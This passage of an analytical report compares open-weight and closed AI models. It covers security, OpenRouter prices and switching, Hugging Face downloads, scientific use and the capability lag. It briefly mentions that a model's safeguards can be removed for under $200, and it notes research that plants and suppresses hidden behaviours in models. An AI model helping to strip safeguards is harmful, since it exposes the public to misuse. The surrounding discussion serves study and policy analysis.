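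Maintainers who receive vulnerability reports see the same thing. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the experience of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations and some of the most heavily audited code in the world. In February, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of AI-written reports about bugs that didn't exist. AI-written reports then returned in large numbers, but this time most were good.

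People clearly read open-source code much less than Raymond assumed. The blog Open Source Security concludes that nobody was looking at it, which goes too far, because people had already found plenty of flaws, and AI might find as many in closed programs if it could read their source. The blog suggests that open-source code was often good because programmers feared that someone might look, which corresponds to a lower *K* in Anderson's model.

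Finding flaws makes software safer only if someone fixes them. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then, 75 had a patch. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches weird and complained that Anthropic withheld the details. Stenberg's experience explains at least part of the low number. Each report takes hours or days to assess, few include a fix, and several people send in the same flaw because they run the same tools. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) notes that many projects also lack reliable funding. AI can write patches too, but about half of them don't work, according to research that Keith Hoodlet discusses in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). Filtering the findings before reporting them helps. *Maintainers don't need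 more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Attackers can use the same tools. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret until a fix is ready protects users less than it used to. The fix can be one of those clues. Roi Nisimi, Bressers's guest in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), looked for security fixes that projects had made in their main code but not in the versions people were using. Such gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find. In Anderson's terms, *t* is rising quickly for both attackers and defenders, and the assumption that programmers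 fix bugs at once matters more than it did.

### How weights differ from code

| | Source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A programmer can follow what each line does | Nobody can tell what a number does by reading it |
| Cost of production | Mostly labour, in small pieces over many years | A very large sum before the first release |
| Outside improvements | The project can merge them into its next version | Outsiders publish separate derived models |
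| Fixes | Usually a small patch, which many systems install automatically | Usually new weights, which users have to adopt; existing derived models keep the fault |
| Who does the work | Volunteers and the staff of many companies | Usually one company per model |

Readability matters most for the security claim, because the reasons for a model's behaviour may lie in unpublished training data. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training text included formal Nigerian English, though outsiders can only guess. Outsiders can still test the model and analyse its internal numbers, and researchers plant faults in models to measure how much these methods reveal.

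The analogy is also weaker for shared improvement. Intel and AMD write the parts of Linux that support their chips, and everyone who uses Linux benefits. Apple built Darwin, the core of macOS and iOS, from older open-source code. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can do neither with weights alone, because they cannot predict how a change will affect the rest of the model or rebuild it without the training data. This is overstated, since in January 2025 DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on reasoning examples from its own R1 model, without either company's training data, and published versions that were much better at mathematics. But Meta could not merge those weights into the next Llama as Torvalds merges a patch into Linux, and anyone who fine-tunes a model has to repeat the work when a better one comes out.

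Rewriting the widely used open-source packages would cost $4.15 billion, enough to pay for about eight models at $500 million each. Open-source contributors never had to raise such sums in advance, because a program can begin as one person's project and be useful within weeks.

Open-source software relies less on volunteers than people often suppose. Companies pay for much of the work on Linux, and The Decoder reports that 5% of developers, nearly 3,000 people, created 96% of the value that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. Open-source software and open-weight models differ more in what happens when a company leaves. If Intel stopped contributing to Linux, others could carry on from the same code. When Meta stopped publishing its best models, outsiders could keep modifying the old Llama weights but had no way to make the successor Meta would have trained. Open code can also leave others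 dependent on one company. Microsoft's Edge and other browsers are built on Google's open-source Chromium, which gives Google a great deal of control over how the web develops.

Whether a fix reaches users depends partly on whether they want it. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, separates harms that people running a model want to avoid from harms they intend. The software analogy works fairly well for the first kind. A hospital that learns of a fault in its model will want the corrected version, as website owners did after Heartbleed. But a criminal who writes malware with a model will not install a safer one, and Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing a model's safeguards at under $200.

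CISA still takes encouragement from the long argument over publishing hacking tools, in which most security experts concluded that the tools helped defenders more than attackers, who would often have got them anyway. But those tools attack software, which defenders can patch. In his reply to the letter on Anthropic's website, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while the defence would take years. Anderson's equivalence would not hold in that case, because it assumes defenders can fix a weakness as soon as they find it.

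## Market data on prices and switching

Most of the public data on what people pay for AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one interface. Developers pay each seller's listed price plus a fee of about 5.5%, and can change models by editing one line of code.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that it handles at most about 1% of paid API use. Its data exclude chatbots such as ChatGPT, large companies with negotiated contracts, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenRouter's buyers are probably the most sensitive to price and capability, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Its revenue has also grown ten- to thirtyfold a year, while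 OpenAI's total revenue roughly tripled and Anthropic's rose about four and a half times. The data therefore show what buyers do when switching is easy, but market shares on OpenRouter may be far from those in the whole market.

### The $24.8 billion that buyers did not save

Nagle and Yue recorded AI model use and prices from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed ones. In one week in September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, while models from DeepSeek, the highest-earning open-weight developer, brought in $76,000.

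To estimate what buyers could have saved, Nagle and Yue compared each closed model, in each week from June to August, with open-weight models that were both cheaper and better on a benchmark. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA (75% to 67%) and on a set of programming problems, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. If buyers sent 100 billion tokens to GPT-4.1 in a week, Nagle and Yue would move all of them to Qwen and count a saving of $182,000. Where no open-weight model was both cheaper and better, they left the tokens with the closed model. These switches would have cut total spending by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose among several suitable replacements. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimated market of $35.1 billion and got savings of $24.8 billion a year.

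The $24.8 billion includes only switches that would not lower benchmark performance. Moving every token to open models would cut spending by about 85%, or $30 billion, at the average prices above, but buyers who needed the best closed models would get worse ones.

Nagle and Yue consider their estimate conservative because OpenRouter attracts people who are willing to try open models, and buyers elsewhere probably pass up even larger savings. But other assumptions make it too high. The $35.1 billion is projected from a survey-based figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, so it assumes that spending tripled in the second half. The calculation also assumes that the replacement model uses as many tokens as the original. Extra tokens would matter little when the price gap is tenfold, as with Qwen and GPT-4.1, but could wipe out the saving when it is twofold. The calculation also holds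 prices fixed, although hosts would have needed far more chips if most of the market had moved to them at once.

Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, notes that the figure leaves out the cost of switching. The article describes the $24.8 billion as a saving for the global AI economy, but most of it would be revenue that closed developers lost. It measures a gain to buyers, some of which would come at the expense of whatever the developers would have done with the money. (Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open models.)

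### Why buyers stayed with closed models

Nagle and Yue list about ten possible reasons why buyers stay with closed models, but test none of them. Buyers may have tuned their prompts to one model, want a supplier they can hold liable, distrust Chinese models, or wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data. Nagle told Eastwood that companies build extensively on a closed model, so switching may be worthwhile eventually but "in the short run it will be costly."

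Inertia is unlikely to be the main reason on OpenRouter, because buyers there change models often and so presumably know about DeepSeek. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* follows model versions from 2024 to 2026. After its launch period, the median frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost over its first year. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week of reaching OpenRouter.

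A better explanation may be that the benchmarks didn't measure what buyers were paying for. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Nagle and Yue compared models on exam questions, contest-style programming problems and people's votes on chat answers, none of which shows whether a model can work through a large codebase for an hour without breaking something. A buyer who paid ten times as much for Claude may have had good evidence from their own work that it was worth the price. More than half of the use of open-weight models was role-play and storytelling, where an occasional mistake does little harm.

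Openness itself may not have deterred buyers. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. But they compared models from DeepSeek and Alibaba with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and these companies differ in reputation and much else. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* compares open and closed versions from the same developer and finds no clear effect in either direction, though the estimate is imprecise. If openness had no effect, the closed developers' advantage came from their brands and the unmeasured quality of their models, and an open-weight model from one of them might have sold as well as a closed one.

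### The shift in 2026

Aubakirova and colleagues put the open-weight share of tokens at about a third in late 2025. They work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter. The share rose around major releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and stayed up afterwards, which suggests that people kept using the new models after trying them. They thought the market had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%.

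The equilibrium didn't last. Taboga tracked the closed models of the four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI):

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models of the four leading US developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

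Almost all of the change came in the first half of 2026. In those six months, traffic to the four developers' closed models nearly tripled, while all other traffic grew more than fifteenfold. Over the full eighteen months, traffic to those closed models grew almost fortyfold. Open-weight models therefore took most of the growth without shrinking the closed developers' business, although closed models might have grown faster without that competition.

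The remaining 77% of tokens in July 2026 went to both open-weight models and closed models from other companies. A developer's share of tokens can also differ from its share of revenue. If prices had stayed at their 2025 averages and all the other tokens had gone to open-weight models, the four developers would still have earned about 70% of the revenue from 23% of the tokens.

These records don't show why buyers moved. Open-weight models had improved, but usage had also changed. By 2026 the largest applications on OpenRouter were mostly agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. Someone who spends $50 a month has little reason to switch, but a company whose agent uses billions of tokens has a strong reason to test a cheaper model and can recover the cost of switching within weeks. Taboga gives the example of Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from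 Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### DeepSeek R1 was cheap and Kimi K3 was not

DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 was much cheaper per token than OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, though open weights don't guarantee a low price. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in January 2025, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. R1 would have had to use 27 times as many tokens to cost the same per task, so the price per token was a good enough guide to which model was cheaper to use.

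List prices, quoted per million tokens, were a poor guide to the cost of running Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga compares list prices with the cost of running each model through the full set of tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That cost also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

| Model | Weights | Input price | Output price | Cost of the full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
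| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's saving over GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller than expected from the difference in token prices, because K3 used about 130 million output tokens where the typical model used 63 million. K3 was also less than half as fast. The cheapest model in the table, Grok 4.5, is closed and was slightly less capable than K3, so a buyer in July 2026 could have spent less without open weights.

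Even the evaluation cost only approximates what a buyer pays, since the buyer's own work may need longer or shorter answers than the tests do. It also leaves out the cost of correcting mistakes.

### What investors expected

Stock price reactions to the two releases fit this difference. R1 hit Nvidia hardest, and K3 hit smaller Chinese developers. The overall market fell by almost the same amount each time. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% after both releases, and the Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0% after R1 and 3.1% after K3. Taboga interprets the first fall as a response to news that AI might need fewer chips, and the second as a response to news that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at the going price. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open-weight models but earn most of their money elsewhere, rose slightly after R1 and barely fell after K3.

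Both windows were in earnings season, and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but Taboga measures from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January, because market commentary identified that as the time of the reaction. This window is a single trading day chosen partly because prices moved on it, so the fall is bound to look large.

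The bond study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, uses 47 releases instead of two. It reports that long-term yields rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, but the rise is less certain, and in some checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Many of the windows around releases overlap, and the method assumes that developers choose release dates without regard to anything else that moves bond yields. Expected inflation also rose around open releases, whereas it would have fallen if investors mainly expected open weights to lower prices. But this is weak evidence, because a few dozen model releases have a tiny influence on inflation compared with energy prices or central banks.

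### Whether open weights brought closed prices down

Companies that host open-weight models compete on price. Nagle and Yue found sixteen companies selling DeepSeek V3 at different prices, while all five channels for Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same. Open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). It is harder to tell whether open-weight models also made closed ones cheaper.

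Closed models have become much cheaper for what they can do. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices by hand, starting with OpenAI's closed GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also closed and far better, cost $0.10, or 1/600 as much. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $10 in 2023, when open-weight models were still well behind. Prices can evidently fall a long way without much pressure from open weights.

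Du argues that competition made prices fall faster from May 2024, when a statistical test shows a break in the price series. DeepSeek released its open-weight V2 model at $0.14 around then, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini at $0.15 in July. The similar prices hint at competition between the two. But OpenAI had also launched GPT-4o in May at half the price of its predecessor, so the break could as easily have come from OpenAI's own progress or its rivalry with Google and Anthropic. The test is also weaker than its p-value of 0.005 suggests. It uses 60 prices, only 16 of them from before the break, and the p-value would be correct only if Du had fixed the date in advance rather than searching for the date with the biggest break. Du also claims that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed developers, but reports no test of this.

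Prices in Du's cheapest group of models halved every 1.1 years and those in the middle group every 1.55 years, while the most expensive group showed no clear trend. This is consistent with open-weight models competing mainly with the cheaper closed ones. But Du sorted models into groups partly by price, so a top model that became cheap would count in a lower group, and the top group would still look expensive.

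*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that listed prices barely moved in the eight weeks after the release of R1, the best candidate for a shock to closed-model prices. R1 may still have had an effect, because developers rarely reprice existing models (closed models changed price in fewer than 5% of months). Prices instead fall when a new model offers more for the same money. With capability held constant, they fell by 71% a year. Any effect of R1 would therefore show up in the launch prices of later models.

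Those launch prices both rose and fell. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model, at $1.10 per million input tokens, against $15 for o1. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 was released. Four weeks after releasing o3-mini, it launched GPT-4.5 at $75, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 as they improved, then introduced the more expensive Fable line. Developers seem to have cut prices where their models had close rivals and charged more where they had none. Some of those rivals were open-weight models, and others, such as Grok and Gemini Flash, were not.

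Better engineering accounts for much of the fall as well. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computation about eighteenfold. DeepSeek would have saved that computation even if it had kept the weights to itself, and other developers could have learned the technique from a paper. Du attributes practically all of the fall in costs to software and model design and none to cheaper chips. But Du gets this share by subtracting the effect of hardware from the fall in prices, not in the companies' costs, so it probably includes shrinking profit margins too.

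*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates how much competitive pressure comes from open and closed rivals. In its model of the market, a leading developer that stopped releasing new versions would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. If its closed rivals stopped too, it would still lose about 41%, because the open-weight alternative would keep improving. Closed rivals therefore matter more, but open weights alone would be enough to make a developer keep releasing new versions. The split is approximate because the paper counts free versions of closed models as part of the open alternative and paid open-weight models as ordinary rivals. The estimates also measure market share rather than prices, and a developer losing share can improve its model instead of cutting its price.

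How much a developer has to cut its prices depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That figure understates the effect of a price cut because it compares different models, and better models tend to cost more. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* holds capability constant and estimates a response of about 7%. Even that is probably too low. If a seller lost only 7% of its sales when it raised its price by 10%, it would earn more by doing so, and companies would presumably have noticed. The prices that developers choose imply a response of about 14% to 19%. That is enough for cheap open-weight models to put pressure on closed ones, but far less than if everyone bought the cheapest adequate model.

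How much open weights have saved buyers so far depends largely on their effect on the prices of closed models. Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open-weight models would have paid in 2025 if they had had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The total was only $350 million to $1.23 billion across the whole market, because few people used open-weight models and those who did could have switched to cheap closed ones such as Gemini Flash Lite. But this estimate assumes that closed prices would have been the same without open competition. If they would have been even 10% higher, buyers of closed models saved about another $3.4 billion, several times the direct saving. None of these studies estimates how much higher closed prices would have been.

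## Records of downloads, derived models and scientific use

Supporters also claim that open weights lead to innovation that would not have happened otherwise. Establishing this requires evidence that many people build on open weights and that they could not have done the same work through an API. Low prices are not enough, because a start-up or a university can build on a cheap closed model too. Public records contain a lot of evidence about how many people build on open weights, but little about what those people would have done without them.

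### What a download counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of them and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. About three quarters of the downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion weights, compared with a trillion in Kimi K2.

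A download in these figures is any request for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Software projects often load a small model automatically every time they test a change, and each load counts as a download, but a hosting company may download a large model once and serve it to a million customers. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, more than Kimi K2.5 with 11.7 million, though Pythia had been available for much longer. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash handled 27% of the tokens that OpenRouter's most popular open models processed in January 2026, but barely appeared in the download figures. Small models therefore probably account for less than three quarters of actual use.

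In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues removed some of this noise. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they had its full download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, including image and speech models. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights because a few users download huge models, but the median had only 406 million, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

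### Who builds derived models

A derived model is better evidence of innovation than a download, because someone had to change the weights and publish the result. Lambert and Brand counted models whose uploaders named one of the tracked models as the parent. They left out models with five or fewer downloads and copies that only changed the file format. Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

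These are shares, so they show which models people prefer to build on, but not whether people are building more. The count excludes models that companies fine-tune and keep private. It includes trivial variants, and one person can upload dozens of them in an afternoon. A spike in Qwen's share in June 2024 was mostly spam. The count also doesn't show whether a derived model is better than its parent.

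Most releases attract few developers, so publishing weights is evidently not enough to prompt much outside work. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 52 of 4,121 parent models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned models. The benefit comes from a small number of good releases, lately mostly Alibaba's.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights came out in 2022, is the clearest case of outsiders making something new with a released model. Thousands of people made and shared small add-on files that taught it an artistic style or a particular character. According to Longpre and colleagues, models of its type went from under 1% of all downloads to about 20% within a year. The share of downloads going to developers outside the twenty largest rose from about a fifth to more than half. Users couldn't make such add-ons for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's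 closed image generator of the time, so in this case releasing the weights made a difference.

Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Universities' share stayed at 9% to 10%. Much of the recent growth comes from groups that compress models or convert them for particular machines. Three of these groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. This work requires the weights and lets people run models they otherwise couldn't, but it mostly spreads existing capabilities.

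### Researchers' activity after LLaMA

The nearest thing to causal evidence is an event study by Habibi of what researchers did after Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It compares about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models with about 4,800 contributors to twenty popular projects unrelated to AI. All of them used GitHub, a code-sharing site that records each person's code changes, reviews and bug reports. Habibi excluded Meta employees.

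Habibi compared each person's weekly contributions with that person's average before the release. An increase from 4 to 6, for example, would count as +50%. The estimated effect of LLaMA is the average change among the language-model researchers minus the average change in the comparison group, which accounts for anything that affected all GitHub users alike. The researchers' activity dipped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off. The estimated increase was 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the length of the window.

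The percentages exaggerate the change in total activity because they give everyone equal weight. Someone who goes from one contribution a month to one a week raises the average as much as someone who goes from 20 a week to 80. Using raw counts, Habibi found an increase of 0.78 contributions per person per week. Another regression on the counts gives 1.13, which appears to be a ratio and would mean 13% more activity.

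It is also unclear how much of the increase was due to LLaMA. The researchers' activity was already rising relative to the comparison group before the release, and ChatGPT had set off a boom in the field a few months earlier. To exclude the effect of GPT-4, which came out on 14 March, Habibi repeated the analysis on the 17 days after LLaMA's release and still found a clear but smaller increase. But OpenAI opened an API for its ChatGPT model on 1 March, within a week of LLaMA's release, which makes the effects of open weights and cheap closed access very hard to separate.

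The choice of researchers may also have biased the result. Habibi collected the papers in January 2024, so the group probably includes people who started a language-model project after LLaMA came out. Their activity would have increased even if they had never used LLaMA, and the study has no data on which researchers used it. Habibi acknowledges that causal claims are difficult to make here, and aims only to show that an open release can stimulate research.

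Contributions to public projects rose among academics (by 0.43 a week), with no clear change among researchers in industry (0.27), but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differed. A larger rise among academics would fit the idea that open weights mostly help people who can't train a large model themselves. It might also reflect Meta's licence, which allowed only non-commercial research, although LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week. The study makes it somewhat more likely that open weights increase research, but it doesn't establish by how much.

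### Which models scientists choose

Scientific papers are a better record of use than downloads, because researchers usually report which model they used and what they did with it. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined about 522,000 papers that cited any of 1,629 pretrained models. It separated papers that used or customised a model from those that only mentioned it. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted were open.

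That figure is weak evidence about today's language models. Image models made up 62% of the adoptions and language models only 25%. Many of the image models are small, years old and able to run on cheap hardware, so there was little reason to rent them through an API. The data also end in 2024, and from 2020 through 2023 the use of closed models grew by 423% a year from a much lower base, while the use of open models grew by 24% a year.

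Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model for the research itself, rather than for writing or editing. Dunivin focused on papers that used only one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, because their authors had to choose, whereas authors who compare several families tend to include both open and closed ones. GPT's share of the one-family papers fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026. By then open-weight families had also reached 44%.

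Qwen alone accounted for half of these open-weight choices, and Chinese families together for about 61%. Llama's share of the one-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. Among papers with known affiliations, those from Chinese institutions produced 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023, though they made up only a quarter of the 2026 sample. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated these probabilities for 2026:

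| Model the paper uses | Authors at a Chinese institution | No observed link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight model | 15.0% | 18.5% |

Dunivin argues that researchers at Chinese institutions aren't choosing openness for its own sake, because they don't use Llama and Mistral more than others do. Price, quality and language probably matter more to them. But open weights could still have mattered. Someone who needs to fine-tune a model on Chinese text would take the best open-weight model for Chinese, which is unlikely to be Llama. OpenAI has also blocked API access from mainland China since 2024, so many of these researchers couldn't easily use GPT instead. Papers with no observed link to China contributed about 40% of the growth.

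The affiliation figures are unreliable, because Dunivin could find author countries for only 40% of the 2026 Qwen papers. Research that used an open-weight model also may not have required access to the weights. For example, a psychologist who sends survey answers to DeepSeek's API uses it the same way others use GPT, and may have chosen it for its low price.

### What poorly funded labs still cannot do

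*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,019 papers on language processing published since 2023. Open-weight models appeared in 54% of them and closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in 48% (many papers used both). Universities can download any open-weight model, but many can't run the large ones. Of the open-weight models of known size in the study, 44% had 7 or 8 billion weights.

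Memory requirements explain much of this preference. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. An A100 chip holds up to 80 gigabytes, and *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that papers in this field use it more than any other chip. A model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 A100s, for its weights alone. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it fits on a single eight-chip server, which a lab can rent for tens of dollars an hour, so a short experiment is affordable. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about eight times as much memory as running the uncompressed model, or about 200 chips. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory, but they limit what a researcher can change.

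These limits affect which questions people study. Only 13% of the papers covered by *The Role of Computing Resources* concerned the initial training of models, while 36% concerned adapting finished models and 49% running them. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights. The average newly built model was 6.9 times as large as the average adopted one. Papers that used models ten times as large got about 1.2 times as many citations, but rich and well-known groups can afford larger models and would probably get more citations anyway.

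Use of the largest open-weight models is also the most concentrated among institutions. Dong and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every institution has an equal share of use and close to 1 if one institution accounts for all of it. In 2026 the index was 0.90 for open-weight models above 70 billion weights, and 0.82 to 0.83 for both closed models and open-weight models of up to 10 billion weights. Part of the gap arises because fewer papers use the large models, so more institutions have no papers that use them.

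More surprisingly, researchers in poorer countries seem to use open-weight models less than those in richer ones. Where the share of a country's papers using these models was 10 percentage points higher, income per person tended to be 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. The use of closed models had the weakest link to income. These are only correlations, but hardware costs are a plausible reason for them. Open weights are free, but running them requires chips, which cost money, whereas an API user pays a few dollars at a time and needs no hardware. A university with a modest set of chips gains most from open weights. A lab with none may gain more from API credits, whether for an open model or a closed one.

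### Whether subsidised API access would have been enough

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) provide the most direct evidence on this in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. They read mostly highly cited papers that mentioned any of eight well-known open-weight model families, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required the weights. They then checked whether a researcher could have done the same through a closed developer's API, using OpenAI's as the standard.

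| What the researchers did | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed API |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examine its internal numbers | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compress it | 27% | No |
| Alter it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continue its general training on a large body of text | 8% | No |
| Combine it with another model | 8% | No |
| Test it on different hardware | 1% | No |

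OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data and let users adjust a handful of settings. It reported a few measures of progress but nothing about what had changed inside the model. That was enough for someone who wanted a model to answer in a certain format, but not for someone inventing a new way to fine-tune. In 2021, for example, Stanford researchers developed prefix-tuning, which adapts a model while leaving most of its weights unchanged, using GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released. Other researchers have cited their paper more than 4,000 times.

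The table doesn't show how much research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only sent prompts to a model and read the answers, which anyone can do through an API. Researchers used GPT-4 or Claude 3 this way in all 129 of the papers Miller and colleagues found using those models.

In a study of half a million papers, scientists customised 40% of the open models they adopted and used the other 60% unchanged. A free API offering all of those models could in principle have served most of that 60%, though not work that examined a model's internals. A fine-tuning service could have served some of the 40%. So perhaps half or more of the work with open models did not strictly need the weights, though this figure comes mostly from older image models and may be different for language models. Scientists also customised 18% of the closed models they adopted, so closed access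 allows some of this work.

A developer that subsidised access would still decide who gets it, and could withdraw a version that a study depends on, making the results harder to repeat. Closed developers also block some requests about biology, chemistry and nuclear physics, and Dong and colleagues point out that these filters can stop legitimate scientists. Miller and colleagues think commercial incentives discourage closed developers from offering deeper access, because it would make their models easier for competitors to copy.

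Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a compromise between offering an API and publishing a frontier model. Developers would have to publish a small version of each frontier model, with 0.5% to 5% as many weights and trained on the same data. Upadhyay and colleagues work at Martian, an AI company, and estimate that a version with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000. They cite experiments in which researchers found a way to suppress a hidden behaviour in a model with half a billion weights and transferred it to one with 3 billion. The behaviour then appeared in under 5% of cases instead of nearly all. Other researchers transferred similar interventions from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. These models are all small, so the experiments don't establish that the same would work on one a hundred times larger.

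Still, most scientists use small models, which closed developers can publish without giving away their best work, as Google does with Gemma and OpenAI with gpt-oss. The scientific record is therefore a strong argument for publishing good small models, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights of frontier models. The exception is research on abilities that only the largest models have, because current closed APIs don't let researchers examine those models' internals.

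## Measurements of how fast open-weight models catch up

Most scientists can manage with small models, so the hard decisions are about models near the frontier, which could also do the most harm. Supporters of open release often answer concerns about harm by saying that holding weights back is futile. The argument has four steps:

1. Once one developer's model has a dangerous capability, other developers' models will soon have it too, because methods spread and costs fall.
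2. At least one of those developers will publish its weights, or someone will leak them.
3. A developer that withholds its own weights therefore delays public access only briefly.
4. The delay prevents little harm, and in the meantime the public goes without the benefits of an open model.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States banned open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread anyway, possibly with more dangerous capabilities. Hedlin therefore wants the US government to pay for safer American ones.

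Researchers can measure how long the delay in step 3 has been. They call it the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Measuring the lag does not show how much society could do with those months.

### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the lag had averaged three months.

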